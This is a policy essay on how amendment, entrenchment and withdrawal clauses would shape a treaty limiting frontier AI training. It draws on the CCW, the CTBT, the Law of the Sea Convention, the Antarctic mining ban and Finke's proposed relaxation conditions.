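The last two rows hold only if the new party does not express "a different intention". A state could therefore wait until an amendment had tightened a treaty and then try to join on the old terms. Drafters can prevent this by requiring new parties to accept every amendment already in force.

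The share of pairs of parties covered by an amendment is smaller than the share of parties that ratify it. If *r* of *n* parties ratify, the amended text applies to *r*(*r* − 1)/2 of the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. For example, if 70 of 100 parties ratify, it applies to 2,415 of 4,950 pairs, or 49%.

Applying the treaty pair by pair makes sense only for duties that a state can perform towards one country at a time. If states A and B accept a lower compute cap and C does not, A must keep all its training under the lower cap to meet its obligation to B. C then benefits from A's restraint without accepting the lower cap itself.

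If A and B instead agree to loosen the cap and C refuses, both are still bound to C by the original cap, so neither can exceed it without breaching that obligation. The default rules therefore let willing states tighten a compute cap among themselves, while a single holdout can stop them from loosening it. This asymmetry may be useful, but it would have little practical effect if C were unwilling to complain about a breach.

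A small group that uses Article 41 to change a treaty only among its members ends up in much the same position. A commentary on the Vienna Convention, *Article 39. General rule regarding the amendment of treaties*, describes the distinction between amendment and this kind of modification as clear in theory but difficult to handle in practice. One difference is that every party may help negotiate an amendment, whereas Article 41 normally entitles parties outside the group only to notice.

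Each optional amendment can double the number of possible sets of obligations. With two, a party can accept neither, only the first, only the second, or both. With eight, there are as many as 256 possible sets, enough for every party to a 186-party treaty to have a different one. Between any two parties, only the amendments that both have accepted apply.

Repeated cuts to one threshold would produce fewer versions of the treaty if states could accept each cut only by also accepting all earlier ones. There would then be at most *k* + 1 versions after *k* cuts, so five cuts would produce at most six versions rather than 32.

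### Mines and civil wars

The CCW has two versions of its protocol on mines and booby-traps. The 1996 version is stricter. For example, it covers civil wars and bans antipersonnel mines that ordinary detectors can't find. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* (2025) lists 107 of the Convention's 128 parties as having accepted the 1996 version, and 96 as parties to the original. So at least 11 states have accepted only the newer version, and at most 21 have accepted only the older one. Although 84% of CCW parties have accepted the newer version, it applies between the two states in only 70% of the possible pairs of parties.

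States were slow to accept the amended protocol. It had 45 parties in 1999 and 69 by December 2002, according to the Acronym Institute. The final document of the protocol's 2025 annual conference shows that China accepted it in 1998 and the United States in 1999, but Russia did not do so until March 2005, almost nine years after the amendment's adoption. The most recent state to accept, Trinidad and Tobago, did so in July 2024.

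The CCW's other amendment, from 2001, extended the Convention to civil wars. It entered into force in May 2004, according to the United Nations' *Amendment to the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of* (2001). UNODA counted 90 parties to it in March 2025, so 38 CCW parties had still not joined more than 20 years after it took effect. But states continue to join, and UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* (2024) had listed 87 parties nine months earlier. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to Article I of the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on* shows that Afghanistan accepted the extension in 2017, during a long civil war.

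Partial coverage causes less trouble here than it would in a rule on wars between states. A government that accepts the extension limits how it may fight rebels at home, and it gains no advantage by refusing just because a neighbour has. People living in the holdout states lose the most. This probably explains why the amendment could take effect with 20 parties and keep adding more without any of them treating the gaps in coverage as a reason to leave.

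### Nuclear material

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material originally dealt mainly with material in international transport. Its 2005 amendment requires parties to protect nuclear material and facilities at home and to share information about sabotage. To take effect, the amendment needed acceptance by two-thirds of the parties. Tabirian (2016), in *CPPNM Amendment to Enter Into Force Next Month*, reports that Nicaragua brought the number of acceptances to the required 102 in spring 2016. The amendment took effect on 8 May 2016.

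When the amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material took effect, 50 parties to the original convention had not accepted it, according to World Nuclear News' *Amendment to key security agreement enters into force*. The IAEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2024) lists 136 parties to the amendment in February 2024, 34 more than when it took effect almost eight years earlier.

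The two-thirds rule only delayed a two-tier regime by almost 11 years, during which even states that had ratified the amendment had no legal duties under it. The CCW's extension to civil wars needed only 20 acceptances and entered into force after 29 months. A low threshold seems clearly better for rules that are useful to each state that adopts them, such as rules on guarding uranium. A high threshold makes more sense when ratifying early would put a state at a disadvantage.

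### Chemicals that some parties never banned

The Stockholm Convention restricts chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living things. It began with 12 chemicals, and its parties have added more in nine rounds since 2009. The latest round, in 2025, included the pesticide chlorpyrifos, according to South Africa's Department of Forestry, Fisheries and the Environment's *Informing the industry, interested, and affected parties about the specific exemptions available* (2026).

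Under the Stockholm Convention, an addition to the list of controlled chemicals takes effect for most parties a year after they receive notice, unless they refuse it. A state can instead declare when it joins that each addition will bind it only once it ratifies it. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* lists 18 such states among the 186 parties, including Australia, Canada, China, India and Russia.

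The survey of environmental treaties counted 20 added substances, of which Australia had accepted none, India eight and China 11. The Treaty Collection's record, whose latest notification dates from December 2025, still shows no Australian acceptance. India accepted eight listing decisions in December 2020 and has accepted none since. China ratified the 2015 and 2017 additions in March 2023, so it has now accepted the first five rounds of additions but none adopted from 2019 onwards.

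States that have to object in writing also refuse additions, but several later withdrew their refusals. New Zealand withdrew its refusals in 2016, and the European Union withdrew one after 17 months, once it had updated its own legislation. Japan has withdrawn two and kept a third. Britain refused all three chemicals that the parties added in 2023, Singapore and Thailand each refused two, and the European Union, Norway and Ethiopia each refused one.

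The default seems to matter, because an objection is visible and a government may have to explain it, while Australia can stay out of every addition by doing nothing. But states with slow approval procedures, or with more doubts about the treaty, were probably more likely to make the declaration. Slovakia, Spain and Estonia have since withdrawn theirs. An AI treaty could offer the same choice for technical rules about record-keeping or testing, but offering it for a compute threshold would make it easy for the leading states to exempt themselves.

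### How the test-ban treaty avoids two tiers

A ban on nuclear tests would lose much of its value if some parties could keep testing under an older text. According to FAS, the CTBT's drafters therefore designed its amendment rule to avoid a "two-tiered" regime.

A majority of the parties must first agree to hold an amendment conference. At the conference, a majority of all the parties must vote for the amendment, and none may vote against it. Every state that voted for it must then ratify it. The amendment enters into force for all parties, including those that abstained or stayed away, thirty days after the last of these states ratifies.

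Suppose the treaty has 100 parties, of which 60 vote yes and 40 abstain or do not attend. The amendment needs 60 ratifications and then binds all 100. A state can stop it by voting no at the conference, or by voting yes and never ratifying. FAS notes that the second veto gives legislatures a say as well as governments. The two can disagree, as when the US Senate rejected the CTBT itself in 1999, three years after the president had signed it (Congressional Research Service, *Arms Control and Nonproliferation*, 2025).

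Under this rule, a doubtful government keeps more power by voting yes than by abstaining, because only states that vote yes can later block the amendment by not ratifying it. Sponsors need 51 yes votes out of 100, but every further yes adds a ratification that might fail. If each supporter has an independent 99% chance of ratifying, an amendment with 51 yes votes takes effect about 60% of the time, and one with 100 yes votes only about 37% of the time. Sponsors therefore have a reason to ask some supporters to abstain. Those states would then have to accept new obligations that their parliaments had never approved, which some constitutions may not allow.

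Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention has the same requirements for adoption and entry into force, so its parties have both vetoes too. The main difference is that one-third of the parties, currently 65, can call an amendment conference under the Chemical Weapons Convention, while the CTBT requires a majority. Under either treaty, one determined opponent can keep the old text in place for everyone. Their drafters accepted that the text might become outdated so that all parties would remain bound by the same one.

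### If a leading AI state rejects a lower cap

Suppose 30 states, including the two that lead AI development, have a treaty that caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP. They adopt an amendment that cuts the cap to 10^23, and every state ratifies it except one of the two leaders.

The holdout's developers can now use ten times as much compute as anyone else. That advantage equals about 2.1 years of algorithmic progress if efficiency triples each year, or 2.5 years if it grows 2.5-fold. The best models the holdout could legally train would stay at least two years ahead of its rival's if both have the same algorithms. The lead could grow if the holdout used its better models to speed up research.

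Whether the rival keeps to the lower cap probably depends on what it fears. Suppose it worries mainly about losing control of a model, and each leader's largest runs carry an independent 1% chance of disaster each year. If the rival stops its own runs, the total risk falls from about 2% to 1%, so it gives up all of its largest runs for half of the safety that the amendment was meant to provide. If it worries more about the holdout gaining a military lead, its restraint makes that lead more likely. In that case the rival would be foolish to ratify first, and both leaders could end up outside an amendment that each would have accepted if the other had.

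The remaining 28 states might readily ratify, because most of them never planned a training run above 10^23 FLOP. Their companies could still rent data centres in the holdout state and train larger models there. Article 29 of the Vienna Convention normally makes a treaty binding on a party for its entire territory, but it does not extend the treaty to what that party's companies do abroad. The amendment would have to expressly cover training runs that those companies conduct in other countries.

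Inspectors would have to apply two limits. A run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP would be a violation in 29 countries and legal in the thirtieth. The draft by Scher and colleagues leaves clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. At the training speed they assume, a cluster of that size would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP but only ten weeks to reach 10^23, so the amendment would have to make states declare smaller clusters too. The holdout would go on declaring only the larger ones. Inspectors could check that it obeyed the old cap, but they could easily miss a foreign company's run in a small data centre there.

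The inspection agency's members would also have to decide whether the holdout could vote on how to enforce a limit it had rejected. Under the CCW, only states that have accepted a protocol may adopt amendments to it, which is a sensible model. Without such a rule, the holdout could weaken the lower cap, which would bind only the other 29 states.

Chip exports are harder to settle. Some frontier AI drafts would deny AI chips to states outside the treaty, but the holdout is still a party. The original text governs its relations with the other 29, and would presumably let them sell it chips. The holdout could then use those chips in a training run ten times larger than the sellers allow at home.

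The amendment could forbid its parties from selling AI chips to any state that had not accepted the lower cap, as long as the original treaty did not guarantee that trade. The Montreal Protocol similarly restricts trade with non-parties, and for this purpose it treats a state as a non-party for any substance whose controls that state has not accepted. The chip rule could put real pressure on the holdout if the states that make chips and chip-making equipment had all ratified. It would work less well if the holdout made its own chips, or if it had two years between adoption and entry into force to stockpile them.

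### Autonomous weapons

An amendment on autonomous weapons could be worth having even if several military powers rejected it. Suppose a CCW protocol on autonomous weapons existed and most of its parties added a ban on those that target people. The ban would protect people in wars between ratifiers, and a ratifier at war with a holdout would not have to fight under a stricter rule than its enemy. If the amendment also covered exports, fewer countries would supply the banned weapons.

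Landmine agreements provide the best precedent. More than 120 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty in December 1997, according to the Congressional Research Service. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined it, but all six have accepted the amended mines protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts mines without banning them completely. A strict rule for many states and a weaker rule for these six have therefore coexisted for more than 25 years.

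That arrangement is less secure for countries next to a powerful holdout. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, gave notice that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty. Applying different rules in different wars would not have helped them, because the treaty also bans possessing mines. An amendment that bans the use of an autonomous weapon should survive partial ratification better than one that bans possessing it. But a ban on use would be harder to verify, since every party could keep the weapon ready.

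### Four remedies

Drafters can replace the default with a rule that prevents or limits a two-tier regime. The table shows how the main options would apply to the amendment that cuts the compute cap from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP.

| Rule | Cap for the holdout | Cap for the other 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Default: two tiers | 10^24 | 10^23 |
| Force for all | 10^23, or none if it withdraws | 10^23 |
| Forced exit | None | 10^23 |
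| Both leaders must ratify | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| States with a set share of computing power must ratify | 10^24 until they do, then 10^23 if it has ratified | 10^24 until they do, then 10^23 if they have ratified |

**Force for all**, under which an amendment binds every party once enough have ratified it, keeps a single text but may not change what a state that refused to ratify does. New limits on training would normally need domestic legislation, and a government that had been outvoted abroad would struggle to get it through parliament. The rule is more promising for matters on which states will accept being outvoted, such as how often they must report.

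**Forced exit**, as in the tropical timber agreement, makes a state accept the amendment or leave the treaty. It can work if membership is valuable enough, for instance if only parties can buy advanced chips. But a state that had accepted a cap of 10^24 FLOP and admitted inspectors no longer has to do either once it leaves. The threat is also most effective against small states, which need the chips and whose departure would matter least. Drafters who want the rule could let a majority of the other parties allow a holdout to stay in the treaty on the old terms.

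**Required ratification by named states** would keep the amendment from taking effect until every leader had ratified it. No leader would have to restrain itself alone, but the old cap would stay in force for everyone and a holdout could demand concessions for its consent. These drawbacks are probably worth accepting for a compute threshold, because a cut that covers only one leader may not last. For the ban on weapons that target people, the requirement would let one military power deny the ban's benefits to all the states that wanted it.

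Conditional entry into force can achieve something similar without naming particular states. An amendment might take effect once states with 80% of the parties' AI computing power had ratified it, so any state with more than 20% could block it. The parties would need a reliable count of chips on a fixed date, or a state could alter the result by buying chips or moving them abroad. An important state with, for example, 15% of the computing power could still stay out while the amendment took effect for the rest.

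A treaty can fail when each state sets its own conditions for ratifying it. SIPRI's *Annex A. Arms control and disarmament agreements* (2023), a list of treaties by the Stockholm-based peace research institute, includes a 1925 convention on supervising the arms trade. The convention needed 14 ratifications and received 16, including those of the United States, Britain and France, but it never entered into force because many governments had made their ratification conditional on ratification by others. Germany, Italy and Japan were among the 22 states that signed but never ratified.

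A single condition in the amendment itself should work better. Each government could see which ratifications were missing, and the first to ratify would have no new duties until the condition was met. The two leaders could then accept the lower cap without either trusting the other to follow. If one never ratified, the amendment would still fail, but the leader that had ratified would not be at a disadvantage.

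States can apply an amendment provisionally before it enters into force for them, which Article 25 of the Vienna Convention allows if the text provides for it or the negotiating states agree. By default, a state can stop by giving notice that it does not intend to become a party. A state could try a lower cap for a year while it waited for a rival to decide whether to ratify, but it could also give notice on the day it began a large training run. The amendment should require at least several months' notice so that the other states could respond before the run was finished.

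## Should a core prohibition be amendable at all?

A procedure that lets states improve a ban usually lets them repeal it too. If two-thirds of a treaty's parties can add a rule on inspections, the same majority can delete the article that bans superintelligence, unless the treaty provides otherwise. Drafters can guard against this with an entrenchment clause, which forbids amendment of a provision or makes it harder to amend than the rest of the treaty. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea forbids any amendment of one principle, and the 1991 environmental protocol to the Antarctic Treaty makes its ban on mining unusually hard to lift.

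### Why lock a ban?

States gave up little when they banned mining in Antarctica, because nobody was mining there. A ban on frontier AI would restrict an existing industry, and states would forgo more by keeping it as the technology became more valuable. Finke, whose July 2026 paper asks how an agreement to limit AI should end, assumes that its signatories would expect unrestricted development to raise economic growth substantially. Finke also expects companies to put a lot of effort into meeting whatever condition would lift the limit, regardless of why governments had chosen that condition. Armed forces would add to the pressure to lift the limit if they suspected a rival of cheating.

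Opponents of the ban would have to win only one of these arguments to repeal it. If they have a 5% chance of doing so each year, they have a 64% chance of doing so within 20 years. That risk is tolerable for most laws, because a later government can restore them. But restoring the ban would be useless if developers had already built a system that nobody could control.

Keeping a ban too long also does harm, but the harm is more limited. Suppose a catastrophe would be as bad as losing 1,000 years of advanced AI's benefits. Keeping the ban for one more year is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. The argument's weak point is its assumption that another year would lower the risk. It might not if the ban also stopped the research needed to make AI safe.

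A third argument is that states give up more when they expect the bargain to last. A government that hands over its AI chips wants assurance that its rivals cannot vote themselves an exemption later. Sponsors of one set of amendments made a similar point at the law of the sea conference in 1982. According to a United Nations record, they could not see why two-thirds of the parties should be able to change a text whose negotiators had spent years seeking everyone's consent.

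### Why leave it open?

The negotiators may get the ban wrong. They would be defining superintelligence before anyone had seen it, and the definition would need correcting if it turned out to cover useful medical software or miss a dangerous system. Making a compute threshold unamendable would be even worse, because the parties could not lower it as algorithms became more efficient.

Safe development may also become possible. The ban would then be unnecessary, but people who could have been cured with the help of a more capable model would lose just as much from it as when it was needed. Finke notes a proposal that humanity should never develop certain levels of AI capability, but most proposed limits on AI are intended to be temporary.

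A state that cannot change a treaty may leave it or cheat. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships and their guns. According to Finke, several parties broke it outright or in spirit before Japan gave notice to end it. Easier amendment might not have saved the treaty, since Japan wanted a larger navy than the others would have agreed to.

### One protected sentence in the law of the sea

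The Convention on the Law of the Sea protects a principle that Article 136 states in one sentence: "The Area and its resources are the common heritage of mankind" (Institute for Maritime and Ocean Affairs, *Article 136*). The "Area" is the seabed beyond the limits of national jurisdiction. Under Article 311(6), the parties agree to "no amendments to the basic principle relating to the common heritage of mankind" (United Nations, *Final Provisions*). They also agree that "they shall not be party to any agreement in derogation thereof", which rules out side deals that depart from the principle.

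The rules on how states may use the Area have much less protection. The Council and Assembly of the International Seabed Authority can approve amendments to these rules, and an amendment binds all parties one year after three-quarters of them have ratified it. The convention therefore combines an unamendable principle with a Hard Majority procedure for amending the rules that implement it.

Those rules soon needed changing. In 1982 President Ronald Reagan announced that the United States would not sign the Convention because it objected to the regime for seabed mining. By June 1994, consultations had produced a new agreement that appeared to remove the obstacles to general membership, according to *The 1994 Agreement and the Convention*. It cancelled the conference that was to review the mining regime but required later amendments to maintain the underlying principles, according to the clause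 in Law Insider's *Review conference*. These changes might have been much harder to make if Article 311(6) had covered the whole mining regime.

An AI treaty that entrenched only the sentence "no state shall develop superintelligence" would be similarly easy to repair. But states could also easily make the ban ineffective, for example by raising the compute threshold or redefining superintelligence so that no planned model qualified.

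### Can all the parties undo an "unamendable" clause?

The parties to a treaty can remove a core prohibition if they all agree, even if the treaty forbids amending it. The 1966 *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties*, by the International Law Commission, the UN body of legal experts that prepared the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, concludes in its commentary that all the parties together can always end a treaty, whatever its terms on termination. They can also choose the form of their agreement. Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, reproduced by AALCO, allows termination "at any time by consent of all the parties". The same states could therefore end the treaty and sign a new one without the ban on the same day.

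An unamendable clause is therefore in effect a requirement of unanimity, and its value depends on how easy amendment would otherwise be. If a treaty has 100 parties, all of them vote, and two-thirds can change the text, entrenchment would raise the number of states that must agree to a repeal from 67 to 100. Under a Hard Veto the number is already 100, so the clause would add almost nothing. Entrenchment would make the most difference in the draft by Scher and colleagues, which lets the United States and China amend even the ban on superintelligence by themselves.

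A side deal among only some of the parties would break the treaty but would not automatically be void. The International Law Commission explains that a later agreement contrary to a no-derogation clause may make its parties responsible for a breach while remaining valid. If two parties to an AI ban secretly exempted each other, the rest could demand that they stop, and could perhaps suspend some of their own obligations. The other parties would probably have these rights even without an entrenchment clause, because the Commission says general treaty law does not permit some parties to change the substance of a disarmament treaty among themselves.

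Only a peremptory norm (*jus cogens*) makes a conflicting treaty void. Members of the Commission suggested the bans on genocide, piracy and the slave trade as examples. According to a United Nations record, Chile proposed recognising the common heritage principle as a peremptory norm during the law of the sea talks, and Niger supported the idea. The final text of Article 311(6) does not describe the principle as peremptory, and such wording would not have made it so. A norm becomes peremptory when the international community of states as a whole accepts it as one, and the parties to a treaty cannot achieve this just by writing that no exceptions are allowed. If thirty states banned superintelligence by treaty, the ban would therefore be an ordinary treaty rule, whatever its wording.

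Article 311(6) protects the principle in Article 136, but it doesn't expressly protect itself. A majority might try to delete Article 311(6) first and then amend the principle. Other parties would have a good argument that this was an evasion, but an AI treaty could settle the question by making its entrenchment clause protect itself as well as the core prohibition.

### How the Antarctic mining ban can end

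Article 7 of the Antarctic protocol is also a single sentence: "Any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research, shall be prohibited" (Centre for International Law, *1991 Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*, 1991). The ban has no end date. The belief that it expires in 2048 is so widespread that the parties adopted a resolution in 2016 to correct it (Australian Antarctic Program, *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection*, 2016).

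The procedure for lifting the ban changes in 2048. Until then, it requires the unanimous agreement of the Consultative Parties, the states with voting rights in Antarctic affairs. From January 2048, 50 years after the protocol entered into force, any one of them can call a review conference, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol*. An amendment to lift the ban would then have to meet several conditions under Article 25.

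1. A majority of all the parties must adopt it, including three-quarters of the states that were Consultative Parties in 1991. There were 26 of these, so at least 20 must agree.
2. Three-quarters of the Consultative Parties must ratify it, including all 26 of the original ones.
3. It must contain a replacement. Under paragraph 5, in the Biodiversity Center of Japan's *Article 25*, the ban continues "unless there is in force a binding legal regime" for mining, with an agreed way to decide whether any mining is acceptable.
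4. If the amendment has not entered into force three years after its adoption, any party may give notice that it is leaving the protocol. It is free two years later.

The United States made this last rule a condition of its support. In April 1991 the delegates' draft required every Consultative Party to agree to any change. According to a US senator's statement on the Vote Smart website, President George H. W. Bush had sent his negotiators to seek a temporary ban of perhaps 20 or 30 years. A British minister told parliament that in June, when other governments were ready to accept the text, the United States asked for more time to consider how parties could amend the ban (Hansard, 1991). Bush accepted a revised version on 3 July. In a statement published by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1991), he said the new wording protected Antarctica "without foreclosing the options of future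 generations".

Under the adopted text, a state can leave the Antarctic mining ban only after a conference has adopted an amendment to lift the ban and that amendment has not entered into force within three years. Even if a conference adopted one in 2048, no state could leave by this route before 2053. These terms are narrower than critics feared when they thought the United States had wrecked the ban. Green Left's *U.S. targets last wilderness* reported that the change would let any one nation withdraw after 50 years and start mining. The meeting's chairman, Carlos Blasco, expected the ban to be "virtually impossible to reverse" even after 50 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *31 Nations Sign Pact to Protect Antarctica* (1991).

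The exit rule weakens the veto that each of the 26 original states holds over ratification. Suppose 25 of them ratify a strict mining regime and one refuses. The refusal keeps the ban in force, but it also lets states that want to mine leave after three years and operate under no regime. The holdout therefore has a reason to accept strict regulation rather than risk unregulated mining.

For AI, the most useful part of Article 25 is its requirement that a replacement regime be in force before the ban is lifted. A treaty could likewise keep its ban on superintelligence until there is a binding regime with an agreed way to decide whether a particular system is safe enough to build. Governments could not then lift the ban out of optimism and leave the details for later. But the clause would have to specify what the regime must achieve, since otherwise a weak licensing scheme could satisfy it.

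### Finke's conditions for ending an AI limit

Finke's paper examines what such a regime might have to achieve. It assumes a treaty capping training compute that NATO's members and China have signed but some less capable states have not. It also assumes that no party can switch off another's data centres, so states comply mainly to protect their reputations. Meeting a "relaxation condition" lets the parties raise the cap, and meeting a "termination condition" ends the agreement.

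Finke surveyed how other agreements end: START (the 1991 US-Soviet treaty on strategic nuclear arms), the Washington Naval Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 2017 nuclear weapons ban, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris climate agreement, and the ozone convention with its Montreal Protocol. None defines a point of success at which the treaty would end. A few have fixed terms, such as START's 15 years, and the rest mostly specify how a dissatisfied state may leave. Arms-control treaties often require the state to cite "extraordinary events" that threaten its supreme interests. The environmental agreements require no such reason, but they make states wait three or four years before giving notice.

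This gives AI negotiators no model for deciding when a limit has done its job, so Finke proposes four criteria for judging a relaxation condition:

- **Accuracy:** does it capture whether the risks are really under control, even when companies are trying to satisfy it on paper?
- **Verifiability:** can everyone tell whether it has been met?
- **Preservation of sovereignty:** does a state keep a plausible way out if its view of the risks changes?
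- **Precedent:** has something similar worked before?

Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This ranking depends on Finke's assumption that the signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, but also expect large benefits from it. The more benefit a government expects, the more it should care about accuracy, because it loses more if the limit stays in place after the danger has passed.

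The paper then grades seven possible conditions.

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better preparedness for the risks | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No relaxation condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single worldwide project to develop AI | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
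| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

The grades are Finke's own judgements, and some are debatable. Finke rates verifiability "high" for a rule that raises the cap after a period without serious incidents, but also says it can be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused an incident. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could stage an incident. A good safety record under the cap would also be weak evidence about the safety of the stronger models that the cap prohibits.

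"Preparedness" is the only condition with a high grade for accuracy. It covers technical safety research and society's ability to cope with AI. The parties could ask a council of experts to estimate the chance of catastrophe over, say, 25 years with and without the agreement. They could instead list research problems that developers must solve first, or require a capable model to withstand determined attempts to make it produce harmful output.

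One trial shows how such a test could mislead. Testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking an AI system's safeguards, and none obtained harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. If the treaty had required only the first test, the parties would have raised the cap.

Nobody can yet write a good condition for relaxing the limits, so Finke recommends leaving that to a later stage. The limits would take effect at the start and last five years. During that time the parties would set up an organisation to propose conditions, which would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The proposals would need the parties' acceptance. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could also leave earlier because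 of extraordinary events, on four months' notice.

Finke's plan resembles the 1985 ozone convention, which committed states to research two years before the Montreal Protocol set binding limits. But Finke puts the restrictions first and has the parties postpone only the rules for relaxing them. This order seems sensible for AI, which moves much faster than ozone depletion.

### What happens in year five?

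The recommendation lets the limits lapse if the parties do nothing, and the arguments for entrenchment show why this is a problem. A state that wants the limits to end can reject the proposed conditions and then refuse an extension, without having to win a vote or persuade anyone that AI is safe.

With 32 NATO members and China, 33 governments would have to agree. If each independently had a 98% chance of accepting the conditions, the chance that all of them would accept would be only about 51%. The real odds might be better, because governments would influence one another and many would probably prefer an extension to nothing. Finke also suggests letting a smaller group of signatories decide if unanimity looks unlikely. But even then, the limits would end if the group disagreed. By that point, five years of better chips and algorithms could have made an unrestricted training run far more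 dangerous than when the treaty began.

Finke also acknowledges that developers who expected the limits to end on a fixed date could prepare for a burst of training, and that the renewal decision would be an obvious target for lobbying. This is partly why the paper gives fixed time limits a low grade for accuracy. A five-year treaty would also reassure rivals less. A government is unlikely to dismantle chip factories for an agreement that may expire before it could rebuild them.

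The Non-Proliferation Treaty's fixed term was better designed. After 25 years, the parties had to decide by majority whether to continue the treaty indefinitely or extend it for one or more fixed periods. Letting it lapse was not an option. In 1995 they made it permanent. An AI treaty could similarly use Finke's five-year deadline as the date by which the new organisation must report, and keep the limits in force until the parties adopt something else.

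That would create the opposite risk, because a country whose companies were doing well under the cap could reject every proposed condition and keep the cap forever. Majority adoption would help, as long as the majority had to include the states with the most advanced AI. The Antarctic solution of letting states withdraw after three years of deadlock is less attractive here, because one state's superintelligence might endanger everyone, a much wider danger than a mine damaging part of Antarctica.

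Finke's main defence of a short term would be that governments may refuse to sign anything longer. The Antarctic talks give some reason to doubt this. The United States wanted a ban of a few decades but accepted one with no end date once the terms included a distant and difficult way out. But it had much less at stake in Antarctic minerals than it has in AI.

### A locked ban with an open exit

A government that wants to escape a ban will take the easiest route available, so making amendment harder helps only if leaving is also hard. The Convention on the Law of the Sea bars any amendment to its common heritage principle, but Article 317 lets any party leave the whole convention on one year's notice without giving a reason. A state that left would remain bound only by duties that exist independently of the convention, which would include the common heritage principle if it is also customary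 law.

The United States could not loosen the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's limits on missile defences without Russia's consent, but it could withdraw by citing extraordinary events, and it did so in 2002. President George W. Bush said that the treaty hindered defences against terrorists and "rogue-state" missiles. An entrenchment clause would not have prevented the withdrawal, because it would have restricted only amendments.

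The Antarctic protocol ties withdrawal to amendment. It has no general withdrawal clause, and under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention a party to such a treaty cannot leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. The protocol allows withdrawal in one narrow case, which suggests that its drafters did not mean to allow it in any other. A state can withdraw this way only after an attempt at amendment, so a state that wants to mine has to seek an agreed mining regime first.

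Suppose an AI treaty required all 30 parties to agree before anyone could lift its ban, but let a party withdraw on four months' notice, as Finke recommends. A government with 100,000 H100 chips could give notice, prepare its data and software, and start training the day its withdrawal took effect. At the training speed that Scher and colleagues assume, it could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times their cap, in under two weeks. The other 29 governments would have little warning beyond the notice period, and some of them would probably give notice too.

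Banning withdrawal entirely would create another risk, since a government that can neither change a treaty nor leave it may decide to break it secretly. The drafts from MIRI and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* allow withdrawal but require a departing state to surrender its chips.

Amendment can also make withdrawal less necessary. Finke's short notice period for withdrawal is meant for an emergency in which a state outside the treaty is catching up with its members. If the members could respond together, for instance by cutting off that state's chip supply, each would have less reason to withdraw on its own. Finke would recommend no withdrawal clause if no outsider could build frontier AI. Persuading the last few capable states to join may therefore protect a ban more than any amendment clause.

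### Do weapons need a different answer?

Many people who want to ban autonomous weapons that target people believe that a machine should never decide to kill a human being, however accurate it is. Advances in technology would not make a ban on this basis obsolete, so its supporters would lose little by making it unamendable. Other arguments against autonomous weapons depend on the technology. If the objection is that commanders cannot predict what a weapon will do, better engineering could eventually answer it, and some militaries already argue that such weapons could make fewer mistakes than frightened soldiers. Drafters who want an unamendable ban would do well to limit it to the part based on moral principle.

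Humanitarian treaties have managed without entrenching their core prohibitions. Two-thirds majorities can adopt amendments to the bans on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. Because an amendment binds only the states that accept it, a majority that voted to weaken one of these treaties would still owe the original duties to every party that rejected the change. Withdrawals have weakened the landmine ban, and the five neighbours of Russia that gave notice in 2025 did not try to amend it instead.

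Exit terms therefore matter more than entrenchment for a weapons ban, particularly in wartime, when a government has the strongest reasons to want the weapon back. The nuclear weapons ban has unlimited duration, but a state can withdraw with 12 months' notice. If the state is in an armed conflict when the notice period ends, it remains bound until the conflict is over. A treaty on autonomous weapons could copy this rule. The rule would not stop a government from leaving in peacetime because it fears a neighbour, as the five states that left the landmine ban did. It might also discourage states with dangerous neighbours from joining, and no state that possesses nuclear weapons has signed the nuclear ban.

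The usual argument for banning frontier AI development is that nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence safely. This implies that the ban should end if somebody finds out how, so a clause making it permanent would contradict the reason for having it. Finke lists three of the conditions that Scher and colleagues propose for ending it: a scientific consensus that methods for controlling superintelligence work, strong safeguards against misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored project that proceeds with caution.

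The case for making a compute cap permanent is even weaker, because compute is only a proxy for the danger. Finke thinks that limits on capabilities, such as an AI system's ability to copy itself without human help, might not need relaxation conditions. A government could consistently support a permanent ban on systems that spread beyond anyone's control while expecting to raise the compute limit. But nobody has yet defined such capabilities precisely enough to prevent a determined developer from evading a ban by staying just outside the definition.
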